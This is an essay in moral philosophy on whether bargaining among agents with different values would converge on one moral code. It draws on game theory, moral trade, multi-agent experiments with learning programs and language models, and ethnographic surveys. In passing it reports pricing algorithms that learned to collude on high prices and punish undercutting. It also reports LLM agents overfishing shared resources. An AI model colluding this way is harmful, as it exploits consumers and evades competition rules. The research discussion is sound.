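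Suppose that there are no moral truths independent of what people value, and that the best outcome for each person is whatever he or she would favour after ideal reflection. Morality is then much less likely to seem alien to anyone, but people have less reason to arrive at the same morality. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would have to agree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. Shared human preferences are far too vague to settle these questions. The two would also have to reflect in the same way, but they might give different weight to simplicity and to their first intuitions, or differ in how far they were willing to move from their present views.

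Moorhouse and MacAskill think that universal moral agreement and disagreement even among humans are both more plausible than agreement among humans alone. Many people expect that humans would agree with each other after enough reflection, but that aliens and AI systems would not agree with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that being human is not enough to bring people to exactly the same ideal, so agreement would need another cause, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view or something in the nature of good experiences. Anything powerful enough to make all humans agree might well lead other intelligent beings to the same view.

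This argument depends on how exact the agreement has to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so a small difference in ideals could lose nearly all of that value. Given that assumption, they are probably right that human nature is not enough. But people don't need to know which brains are most efficient at being happy in order to agree on a ban on murder. They could easily have enough in common to agree on such a ban without having enough to agree on a perfect future.

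### Different ideals, shared constraints

The hedonist and the preference theorist may want to fill the world with different kinds of life and still accept the same limits, since neither wants the other to seize its land or destroy what it has built. Good health stops being a reason to cooperate once everybody has it, but protection from other agents stays useful for as long as those agents could do harm. It may become more useful as their ideals move apart, since they cannot count on each other's goodwill. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between moral views than about agreement.

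Caligula could accept such limits only as a truce with strong neighbours. He would then behave as the contractarians expect, but his values would not change, as the sceptics claim.

Agents' ideals also affect how they interpret moral limits. Suppose the hedonist offers to put people into permanent bliss by removing most of their preferences. The hedonist considers this an enormous benefit, while the preference theorist thinks it is close to killing them. A rule against harm cannot settle the dispute, because they disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against altering people without their consent would work better, at least for adults who can refuse.

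Consent is less helpful in deciding what kinds of beings to create. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine digital minds designed never to complain about their servitude, and even to enjoy it. A hedonist might see nothing wrong with making them, while someone who valued independence might think it monstrous. Asking the servants would not settle the disagreement, because their makers would have determined the answer in advance.

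## Whether bargaining settles the details of a code

A hedonist who wants to create contented digital servants and a neighbour who finds the idea monstrous could strike a bargain, perhaps one that allows a few such servants under strict conditions. Contractarians expect agents to settle many of their differences this way. But a group could usually gain from any of many codes, and its members will rarely all prefer the same one. So even if agents have reason to accept some code, that doesn't determine which one they will accept.

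### Why many codes are stable

Suppose Rose and Bill, who each prefer the other's cap, play their game every week with new caps. If both always give, each gets 2 a week. They could also settle into a rule where Rose always gives and Bill gives two weeks in three. Rose then averages about 1.33 and Bill 2.33. The rule is unfair to her, but she still does better than the 1 she would get if both kept their caps. If each responds to any breach by never giving again, and both care enough about future weeks, neither gains by breaking the rule.

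Game theorists call the general result the *folk theorem*. Roughly, when patient players repeat a game indefinitely and can see one another's moves, any average payoffs the game allows can be stable, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the cap game that lowest payoff is 1, so a rule that favours Rose can be just as stable as one that favours Bill. Never cooperating is also stable.

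Punishment can therefore keep agents to an unfair code as well as a fair one. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, argued in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) illustrates the point with sharecropping, in which a landowner and a labourer split the harvest. In survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, nearly everyone in a village used the same terms, but villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings used different ones. The risk of a bad harvest gave both sides a reason to share the crop, and local history presumably determined the shares.

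Software can behave the same way. In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, learning algorithms repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars, but they arrived at different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings. In another experiment, language-model agents could punish cheats and also anyone who let cheats off. When the prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, two runs out of ten ended with nearly everybody cheating and agents punishing those who punished cheats.

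Some kinds of competition have a single outcome. High-frequency trading firms try to react to price changes before their rivals. Between Chicago and New York, a new cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. No such market settles on a slower pace, because the first firm to invest in speed would profit and the others have no way to punish it. Hutchins needs bargaining over moral codes to work the same way, with every group reaching the same code. But his agents can punish one another, so their situation is more like the villagers'.

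### Three codes for one river

Suppose the trader and the conservationist share a river and are considering three codes. All three forbid killing, theft and fraud, so both agents prefer any of them to anarchy. Code A lets the trader discharge most of its waste, code B requires it to treat the waste first, and code C bans nearly all discharges. The table gives each agent's gain over anarchy.

| Code | Trader | Conservationist | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
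|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 3 | **13** | 30 | 3 |
| **B** | 7 | 5 | 12 | **35** | 5 |
| **C** | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 30.25 | **5.5** |

The numbers measure how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another. The trader's 7 for B means it is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of anarchy.

If the agents want the largest total gain, they should choose A. If they want the worse-off agent to gain as much as possible, they should choose C. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should multiply their gains and choose the option with the largest product, which here is B. (Nash also allowed lotteries. The best one in this case selects B eleven times out of twelve and A otherwise, which is close enough to B to ignore.)

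*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of haggling between language models, lists four conditions that only Nash's bargaining rule meets. The parties should not choose an outcome if another would make one of them better off without hurting the other. Parties in identical positions should gain equally. The units we use to measure an agent's preferences should not affect the outcome. Removing an option the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice.

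The condition about units matters a lot when objectives differ. Suppose we measure the conservationist's gains in units a tenth of the size, so that its 3, 5 and 5.5 become 30, 50 and 55. Its preferences haven't changed, but C now has the largest total (60.5) instead of A, and A now has the highest smaller gain (10) instead of C. B still has the largest product, because all the products are ten times as large.

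Maximising the total gain, or the worse-off agent's gain, therefore requires comparing the trader's gains with the conservationist's. This comparison is hard even between two people. Between an agent that counts money and one that counts species, it may have no right answer, or at least none that both would accept before agreeing on anything else.

Nash's rule isn't the only one that avoids such comparisons. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party should get the same fraction of the most it could hope for. With only three options the fractions can't be equal, so the agents would choose the code in which the smaller fraction is largest. This is again B, which gives the trader 70% of its maximum and the conservationist 91%. Gauthier's bargaining rule gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's when there are only two parties. But a small change in the story is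 enough for Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's to lead to different codes.

### What each agent can do without a deal

In bargaining theory, the *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they fail to agree. So far it has been anarchy, worth 0 to both agents. Now suppose the trader finds another river, so that it would get 4 without any agreement. Its gains from A, B and C shrink to 6, 3 and 1.5, while the conservationist's are still 3, 5 and 5.5. The products of the two agents' gains are then 18, 15 and 8.25, so Nash's rule now favours A, and the conservationist gets dirtier water because the trader could use the other river instead.

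Under Nash's rule, the switch from B to A happens once the trader can get more than 2.5 on its own. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, it happens at 3.4. If the trader's alternative is worth 3, the two rules therefore select different codes, though neither compares one agent's welfare with the other's. The trader would refuse C if its alternative were worth more than 5.5, and B if it were worth more than 7. Above 10, it would have no selfish reason to accept any of the three codes. A better alternative can help the conservationist in the same way. If the conservationist, rather than the trader, had an alternative worth 4, it would refuse A, and Nash's rule would select C over B by 8.25 to 7.

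Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) note in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that a party that stands to gain little from an agreement has a stronger position. They apply bargaining theory to a person torn between several moral theories, treating the theories as the bargainers, and find it unclear what the disagreement point should be. Agents with real alternatives don't have that problem, but the more powerful ones get better terms.

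Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, accepts that the terms of a bargain depend on each side's power. He imagines deep ecologists who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists who want to end suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth 50 to both. They might instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects and other creatures the ecologists care about least. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this deal at about 60. But if the ecologists had a 70% chance of winning, a fight would be worth 70 to them, and they would demand better terms. Tomasik admits that this conflicts with our intuitions about fairness and sees no way to avoid the conflict.

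People exploit weak positions when they can recognise them. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reports games in which players needed a majority to divide a sum of money. In the simplest version, players at the California Institute of Technology tried to form the smallest winning coalition in 86% of their proposals, and in all of those they sought weak partners, who would settle for less. More complicated games led to more equal offers, perhaps partly because players found it harder to tell who was weak.

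*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared humans, language models and programs built to maximise their gains in the same trading game. The programs often refused offers, the language models accepted most of them, and the people made concessions out of a sense of fairness. That sense of fairness makes agreement easier, but people have it before they negotiate. If they need it to reach agreement, their code doesn't come from bargaining alone.

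Theorists can derive a single outcome by specifying the bargaining procedure. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns making offers, and both lose something by delay. If neither makes threats it would not want to carry out, only one division of the gains is an equilibrium, and the more patient party generally does better. This is a serious answer to the folk theorem, but it applies to parties who already have a procedure and know each other's preferences. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each party's valuation is private, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can in general guarantee a deal whenever both would gain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that even the strongest AI negotiators left some gains unrealised.

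Gauthier tried to limit the influence of power by excluding from the starting point of the negotiation any advantages that bargainers got by making others worse off. This rules out gains from plunder, though probably not the trader's second river. The restriction seems reasonable, but agents who have profited from plunder would do better without it, so they have no selfish reason to accept it, and the starting point becomes another detail to dispute.

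### Trading across moral differences

Because the agents care about different things, they can often find a code better than any already proposed. Perhaps the trader could stop all discharges during the few weeks when fish spawn, losing little by it, if the conservationist stopped objecting to discharges at other times of the year. When people make such exchanges for moral reasons, philosophers call it *moral trade*, after the 2015 article "Moral Trade" by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

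In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay for Forethought, Annie wishes more people would recycle, and Bob is bothered by litter. Bob agrees to recycle, and in return Annie stops dropping litter. If each values the other's change of habit at 5 and puts the nuisance of changing their own at 1, each gains 4, and both think the world has become a better place. Neither has persuaded the other, so Bob may still think recycling is pointless.

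Each would gain 5 if the other changed and they didn't, so they face the same temptation as Rose and Bill. Ord noted that moral trade also needs a kind of trust that ordinary trade mostly doesn't. Annie has to believe both that Bob will recycle and that he wasn't going to do it anyway.

In 2008, Ord pointed out that it is wasteful for some charities to campaign for gun control while others campaign against it. Suppose each side has $1 million. If each gave $900,000 to a cause they agree on, such as aid to poor countries, they would still be evenly matched with the $100,000 each had left, and many poor people would be better off. Tomasik suggests several reasons why this hasn't caught on. For example, each side may think its own dollars do more than its opponent's, so they cannot agree on a rate of exchange. Both sides would gain at many different rates, so they still have to choose one, which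 is a smaller version of the problem of choosing between A, B and C.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the potential gains from compromise are enormous. People with common-sense values might want a flourishing Milky Way and care little about distant galaxies, while a minority of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes everything else, each gets nearly all it wants. Groups can also trade when they differ in how soon they want things or how much risk they will accept. Sometimes the same resources can serve both groups' goals. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build a society of beings with plenty of both, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "hybrid good".

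Compromise works much less well when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing and value each additional unit of resources equally, however much they already have. Neither side can then give up resources without a proportional loss. People with similar views can have the worst prospects for compromise. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but believe in different gods, they may have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who cares about the environment.

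An agent may even prefer fighting to compromising. Tomasik imagines one that wants to build a single enormous happy brain, whose value grows with the square of its size. Half the available matter is worth a quarter as much to this agent as all of it, but an even chance of getting everything is worth half as much, so the agent would rather gamble on a fight than split the matter. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but people with sacred values can be almost as hard to bargain with. Offering them money for a concession tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on something else that is sacred.

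Moral trade therefore helps two agents avoid wasteful codes, meaning those that could be changed to benefit both. Among the codes that remain, any switch that helps one agent hurts the other, and trade gives them no reason to prefer one of these codes to the rest.

### Threats

An agent can also improve its terms by making disagreement worse for another agent. Suppose the trader threatens to poison the river if the talks fail, which would leave the conservationist at −2 instead of 0. The conservationist now gains 5 from A and 7 from B. The products of the agents' gains are 50 for A and 49 for B, so Nash's rule selects A, and the trader gets a better agreement without building or giving up anything.

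In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he thinks worthless. He may do better to agree than to refuse, but either way he would probably prefer that she had never existed. This distinguishes a threat from a trade like Annie and Bob's, which left both of them glad to have met.

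Moral concern makes Bob easier to exploit, since Alice could not pressure him by threatening to harm the animals if he didn't care about them. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries a threat out. If somebody does, the damage could be very large. Many people think severe suffering counts for more than a similar amount of happiness, and by that standard a few executed threats could outweigh much of the good from trade.

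The obvious remedy is a rule against threats, but an agent that profits from threats will want compensation for giving them up, and it can threaten the others to get it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. Hobbes's rough equality would help, because agents who can all threaten one another have a common interest in stopping.

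### Groups of learning agents

Researchers can run an artificial group many times and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a society. The experiments from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, but they introduced designs that later experiments build on.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, built populations of 16 small learning programs that chose partners and played a prisoner's dilemma with them over 30,000 episodes. A selfish type learned from its own payoffs. Eight other types learned from different rewards, such as utilitarians, who were rewarded for the total payoff, egalitarians, who were rewarded for equal payoffs, and malicious agents, who were rewarded for betraying a cooperator. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the others.

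By the end, about 70% of players cooperated where utilitarians or kind agents were in the majority. Where most agents followed a norm against betraying cooperators, only 60% did, because those agents kept choosing aggressive partners who exploited them. The egalitarians never learned to cooperate fully, since two players who both defect are also equal. Selfish agents mostly learned to defect, though among egalitarians they cooperated nearly 40% of the time. Although every population played the same game, the level of cooperation depended on which type was in the majority. The agents adjusted their behaviour to one another, but they could not have come to share a moral code, because the experimenters had fixed what each type valued.

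Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, used language models instead. Their simulation, GovSim, gives five agents a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents fish, announce their catches and talk, and then the remaining fish double. If the agents take more than half of a full lake, the stock shrinks, and below 5 tons it collapses. GovSim also has equivalent versions with a pasture and a polluted river. Most of the 15 models never kept the resource going for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs.

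Talking helped the agents avoid overusing the resource. More than half of what they said was negotiation, and the stronger models overused the resource by 22% when they could not communicate. Reminding the agents what would happen if everybody took too much also helped. But when a greedy newcomer joined four agents who had had three months to reach an understanding, the survival rate fell to 33.3%, although in one of the better runs the others talked the newcomer into taking less. Apart from the newcomer, the agents were all copies of one model with identical instructions. The experiment tested whether they could restrain themselves, but they had little to disagree about morally.

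### Language models that make their own rules

More recent experiments let agents decide the rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had language models fish from a shared stock without telling them how their actions affected their payoffs. Agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, and could see how successful their neighbours were. Each round they proposed norms in ordinary language and voted for one. Some started with an altruistic instruction, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish were plentiful.

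Models from the same company ended up with similar patterns of agreement on norms whatever their starting instructions, and these patterns differed between companies. This seems to count against the idea that bargaining determined the norms, because we might expect bargaining either to make the starting values matter a lot or to leave every group with the same norm. Where fish were plentiful, the choice of model accounted for about 28% of the variation in how long a group survived, and the mix of altruists and egoists for about 2%. The gap was smaller where fish were scarce, and there the effect of the starting values depended on the model. Voting did help groups survive. Groups that could neither vote on a norm nor learn from their neighbours lasted about 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all the conditions.

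Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, made the rules binding. Five agents in a version of GovSim wrote laws as short computer programs, tested them, voted on them, and lived under those that passed. Laws could limit catches, move money or expel a member. Rehm ran eight models five times each. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anybody starving from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests. When the lake could not feed everyone, the share rose from 0 to 2.5%.

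The agents could write laws that would have helped, but they voted them down. Laws that visibly expelled a named member made up 17% of proposals, and fewer than 2% of those passed. Rehm then took one real law and varied only the timing of the expulsion and what the preview showed voters. They approved the law 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion was delayed and no one was named. Most voters described the delayed expulsion in their own words, so they evidently understood it. In the worst famine, agents' willingness to accept their own expulsion ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on whether one added sentence was about duty to the community or self-interest.

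When Rehm's agents did not know whom a rule would hurt, they stopped protecting themselves more than others, but they also passed harsh laws they would have refused if they had known. Philosophers have often hoped that such ignorance would lead people to choose better rules, and Rawls built his theory of justice around this idea. A full treasury did more to keep the group together than ignorance did, and agents agreed much more easily when there was more to divide. With 100 units in reserve, 27.5% of groups survived the famine without starvation, nearly all of them by sharing the money instead of expelling anyone.

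Two other experiments address a similar question, but their designs partly determine the answer. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained agents on 25 pairs of opposed roles. One role always wanted the cheapest option, for example, and another cared most about speed. Another model judged whether both agents had consented to the same plan. The agents had different aims, but they were trained to agree, so we learn little about whether they would have agreed without that training.

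In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched, without negotiation, for rules that would help six agents gather resources in a small simulated world. They scored each code as 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival rate − 0.2 × level of conflict. The winning code scored 0.556, against 0.332 for a code written by a language model and 0.249 for instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. The winner was at least as good as the others on all three measures, so it would have beaten them whatever the weights, but the order of the other two depends on the weights. The helpful, harmless and honest code would have come second if avoiding conflict had counted for more than about two and a third times as much as productivity. Someone had to choose the weights, just as someone has to choose between the sum, the product and the smaller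 gain.

### What the models bring with them

Language models might agree perfectly for reasons that have nothing to do with bargaining. They learn from much the same human writing, which includes a great deal about fairness, fishing quotas and the prisoner's dilemma. The effect is easiest to see in the *naming game*, in which agents meet in pairs and score points if they choose the same name for something. In a 2025 experiment by Ashery and colleagues, populations of 24 agents reliably settled on one of ten names. The winning name varied between runs, but some names won far more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference among them.

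*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that, in the detailed records for five models, each of the first twenty meetings ended in a match on the first name in the list, which had a one in ten chance of being picked at random. These agents had nothing to negotiate, because they all had the same habit of picking the first name. Still, when six agents out of 24 insisted on another name, the rest adopted it after 162 further meetings.

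Critics have argued that researchers can't distinguish these conventions from patterns the models memorised in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that populations develop biases their individual members lack, and that small minorities can overturn a convention, which would be odd if the agents were only reciting memorised patterns. This seems to show that interaction matters, but the agents' training may still determine its outcome.

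The size of the group also affects what agents agree on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied choices between two words. As Anagnou and Salge describe the results, small groups of agents could settle on either word, but above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same one. The threshold varied from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The large groups had amplified a slight preference from the agents' training, which a researcher who ran only large groups might mistake for the discovery of the one right answer.

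*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that in groups that mix different models, the stronger model's convention takes over. Stronger models more consistently repeat whatever most of their recent partners said, and this leads the others to adopt the same convention. No name in these games is better than another, so the stronger model wins without having a better argument. Its power also differs from the trader's because it doesn't need to threaten anyone.

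Training can also give models something like interests. Anagnou and Salge call these "emulated stakes", meaning that a model acts as if something mattered to it because people in its training data acted that way, or because trainers rewarded it. In one study, models preferred product descriptions, abstracts and film plots written by other language models more often than human judges did, without being told to. Models may also agree with one another more than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared their judgments with people's on real dilemmas and found that the models relied on a narrower set of values and did not reflect the range of human opinion on cases that divide people. A negotiation between such models would start without some of the disagreement that exists among people.

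### What would show that bargaining leads to one code

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for whether a group of agents has a norm. Its members should come to behave alike. They should stop if they can no longer reward and punish each other, unless the norm has become a habit. When researchers run the group again under similar conditions, it should sometimes settle on a different norm. A universal code that came from bargaining would pass the first two tests and fail the third, as the race for faster trading does. Hutchins predicts such a code, but Anagnou and Salge would not call it a norm.

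To support him, an experiment would need agents with conflicting objectives and, as far as possible, no common training. Small programs that learn from scratch might be better subjects than language models, provided they could revise their rules. Researchers would give groups of agents different starting rules and vary who makes the first proposal. If the groups still arrived at the same code, but only when their members could bargain, the result would be hard to explain by habit or chance. None of the experiments described here combined all these conditions.

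The researchers would also have to decide whether to vary the agents' power. In the river example, a group that bargains by Nash's rule should choose B when neither agent has an alternative and A when the trader's alternative is worth 4. If groups chose B in both cases, their code would be more universal, but the contractarian could no longer explain it as a bargain between self-interested agents, because the trader would be giving up an advantage it could have used.

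## Whether protection from harm is widely shared

The trader and the conservationist disagree about how much waste should go into the river, but all three codes they are considering forbid killing. Hutchins expects most agents to agree on at least this much, and names protection from harm as a principle they would share.

The claim that protection from harm is widely shared could mean that every agent wants others not to harm it, that every agent accepts a rule against harming, or that every agent accepts a rule that protects everyone. Agents that want protection are easy to find, but their wanting it does not show that they accept a rule that protects everyone. An agent can want protection without accepting any rule, and can accept a rule that does not protect most others.

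### Wanting protection and offering it

If harming an agent means interfering with whatever it is trying to do, every agent wants others not to harm it. But nobody could follow a rule against harm in that sense. The trader who sells steel to the paperclip maker interferes with the conservationist, and a shop that cuts its prices interferes with the shop next door. If harm means something narrower, such as killing or causing pain, agents can follow the rule, but some don't want its protection. The paperclip maker feels no pain, and would let itself be melted down if that produced more paperclips. Street's organism that values only its own death would welcome being killed.

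Most agents presumably want others not to kill them, but they can get that protection without offering it to anyone else, by building walls, hiding, or conquering their neighbours first. Many states that don't want to be invaded, for example, have invaded others.

Hutchins's agents start by judging what others do by how it affects them, so the death of a valued trading partner is bad and the death of a competitor might be good. An agent that generalised from these judgments alone might arrive at a rule that nobody may kill it or its suppliers, which would benefit it more than a ban on all killing. Hutchins thinks the agent will go further, because murder generally disrupts cooperation and because a moral rule has to apply to everyone. That may be right, but the wish for protection wouldn't lead the agent to a general ban without bargaining or moral reasoning.

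An agent can also accept a rule against harm that protects very few others. For example, the members of a group might never hurt one another but rob their neighbours.

### Why the strong might accept a ban on harm but resist a duty to help

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman used bargaining to explain why most of us think it much worse to harm somebody than to refuse to help them. He suggested that morality rests on a tacit agreement among people with different amounts of power and wealth. All of them would benefit from a rule against harming others. The poor and weak would also want a rule that everyone must help those in need, but under that rule the rich and strong would do most of the helping and seldom need help. Harman thought the two sides would compromise on a strict ban on harm and a much weaker duty to help.

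To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a ban on harm is worth 3 to the strong and 5 to the weak, after subtracting what each side gives up. A full duty to help is worth −4 to the strong and 6 to the weak. The strong would accept the ban alone but refuse the two rules together, which would give them a net loss of 1. They could accept the ban with a light duty to help, worth −1 to the strong and 2 to the weak, because they would still have a net gain of 2.

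Opinion among philosophers fits this pattern. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, describes duties not to harm as about as well established as any moral duties, whereas philosophers dispute whether duties to help strangers exist at all. Gert's list makes a similar distinction, since he made it a rule not to cause pain and only an ideal to relieve it.

The philosopher Loren Lomasky objected, in *Reply to Harman* (1980), that people who believed this explanation would take the ban on harm less seriously. They would have learned that harming is not in itself worse than failing to help, and that the rich simply refused to accept more than a token duty to the poor. Lomasky found it odd that learning the basis of a moral agreement should make people lose confidence in it. Harman complained that this objection assumed relativism was false, and Lomasky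 agreed that it did.

The objection applies most strongly to people who thought the ban on harm was more than a deal. The paperclip maker never thought so, and would keep observing the ban for as long as it benefited. But a poor person who came to see the duty to help as the result of their weak bargaining position would have good reason to renegotiate once that position improved.

Harman's argument also depends on the weak being able to hurt the strong. If they can't, a ban on harm stops the strong from taking what they want and gives them no protection they didn't already have. The 3 in the example would then be negative, and the strong would have no more reason to accept the ban than to accept the duty to help.

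### What ethnographers have recorded

Anthropologists have described hundreds of societies in detail, so we can check whether their members accept rules against harm. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse report the best-known attempt to find universal moral rules in these records. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour.

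To test this, they searched an archive of ethnographies for what people in 60 societies, from the Maasai to the Highland Scots, thought was right and wrong. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked the relevant ones. They found 962 moral judgments about the seven kinds of behaviour, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who reportedly admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

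This is strong evidence against the idea that moral codes vary without limit, but it is weaker than the 99.9% figure suggests. Just mentioning "property rights" or "family loyalty" was enough for the coders to record approval. Words like "brave" and "fair" also express praise, so an ethnographer who uses them will seldom report that people disapprove.

The larger difficulty is that the seven categories do not include protection from harm. None of the 961 favourable judgments was coded as support for a general rule against hurting people, and several categories include violence as an example of good behaviour.

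| Behaviour | Societies with a favourable judgment (out of 60) | Violence among the coders' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | None |
| Helping family | 47 | Avenging a relative's death |
| Helping one's group | 44 | Going to war to defend it |
| Reciprocating | 43 | Taking revenge for an injury |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | None |
| Being brave | 32 | Courage in battle |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | None |

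Curry and colleagues also reviewed earlier surveys, which found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. In another sample of 168 societies, 90 regarded vengeance by a victim's relatives as legitimate, and 38 of those regarded it as a duty. The entry on property is also limited, since the coders' examples include not stealing "from your group at least".

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the article, thinks that leaving out harm was a mistake. He suspects that people anywhere in the world would blame you for walking up to somebody and punching them in the face. Even the youngest babies that psychologists can test seem to object to hitting, so Bloom suggests that a ban on hitting may be closer to the core of morality than respect for bravery or property.

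Curry and colleagues replied that harm isn't a basic moral category. On their theory, people condemn an unprovoked punch because it is uncooperative, approve of harm in self-defence or as punishment, and are neutral about harm in some contests, including parts of war and rivalry over mates. Both sides would expect people to condemn the punch, but their predictions should differ where nobody is cooperating. If Bloom is right, people will feel that there is something wrong with hurting a complete outsider, whereas on Curry and colleagues' theory they may not. The survey can't settle this because its coders did not look for judgments about harm in general.

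Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 196 more societies, using software to count words associated with the seven kinds of behaviour in their records. They again found most of the seven in most societies, in every region. The larger sample makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual. But word counts are a rough measure of what people approve of, and the list still had no category for harm.

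Moral foundations theory, from psychology, proposes five universal moral concerns, which are care and harm (counted as one), fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *Decoding morality across cultures*). Researchers measure them with a questionnaire, and a newer version divides fairness into equality and proportionality. This version began as a pool of questions tried out on 840 people in the United States and India, according to Atari's *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Atari and his colleagues eventually collected data from 25 populations.

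The questions about care mostly concern compassion for people who are suffering. Somebody could score highly by valuing kindness, which is closer to the duty that Harman expected the strong to resist than to a ban on harm. The score also wouldn't show whom they wanted to be kind to. Curry and colleagues complain that "care" lumps together kindness to relatives, allies and strangers. The complaint is fair, because a universal code has to protect strangers too.

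### Seven wrongs in seven societies

More direct evidence comes from *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), for which Fessler, Barrett and colleagues interviewed 237 adults about particular harmful acts. The participants were members of two indigenous South American groups, the Tsimane' and the Shuar; villagers from Indonesia, Melanesia, Ukraine and the Fijian island of Yasawa; and residents of Californian cities.

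An interviewer read participants seven short stories, in each of which a man harms someone. He steals a stranger's money, beats his wife without provocation, rapes a woman he doesn't know, cheats a stranger in the market, hits a friend who had hurt him by accident, spreads a lie that his rival is a thief, or starts a fight and bribes a witness so that the other man takes the blame. On average, 95.2% of participants called each act bad or extremely bad, and nobody found more than one of the seven acceptable.

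This is impressive agreement among people who live so differently, but the researchers chose acts that were plainly harmful or unjust and left out almost everything that might have excused them. People who agree that a man is wrong to beat his wife without provocation might still disagree about what counts as provocation.

The interviewer then asked people to judge each act again, supposing first that an important local person had said it was not bad, then that it had happened long ago, and then that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven places, people condemned distant and long-past acts less severely. The important person's opinion clearly softened their judgments in four places. The Ukrainian villagers changed their answers a great deal, the Yasawans changed theirs rather little, and the Californians were in between.

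Fessler and colleagues think people condemn wrongdoing partly to protect their reputations and to deter others from wronging them. Condemning a neighbour can achieve both, though it may also start a quarrel, whereas condemning somebody long dead achieves very little. The researchers therefore expected moral judgment to be *parochial*, meaning more severe towards wrongs that are nearby or recent.

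Piazza and Sousa (2016) read the same data very differently in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*. Depending on the place and the question, 77% to 98% of the answers still called the act wrong. Most answers, from 56% to 83%, were no milder than before. They argued that a theory about human nature shouldn't rest on what a minority of people do.

Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016) that they had never expected people to excuse distant wrongs, only to judge them less harshly. Answers that became milder outnumbered those that became harsher by more than four to one when an authority approved of the act, nine to one when it was long past and eleven to one when it was far away. Random changes would have produced about equal numbers of each. Piazza and Sousa's figures imply a smaller overall ratio of about three to one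 in the same direction.

A later study gives a better idea of how large the effect is. Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, put six of the seven stories to 69 people in Los Angeles and 52 in Seoul. The table gives the average ratings on a nine-point scale, where 1 meant extremely bad and 5 meant neither good nor bad.

| Version of the story | Los Angeles | Seoul |
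|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| Authority approves | 2.43 | 2.38 |
| Far away | 2.23 | 2.61 |
| Long ago | 2.31 | 2.64 |

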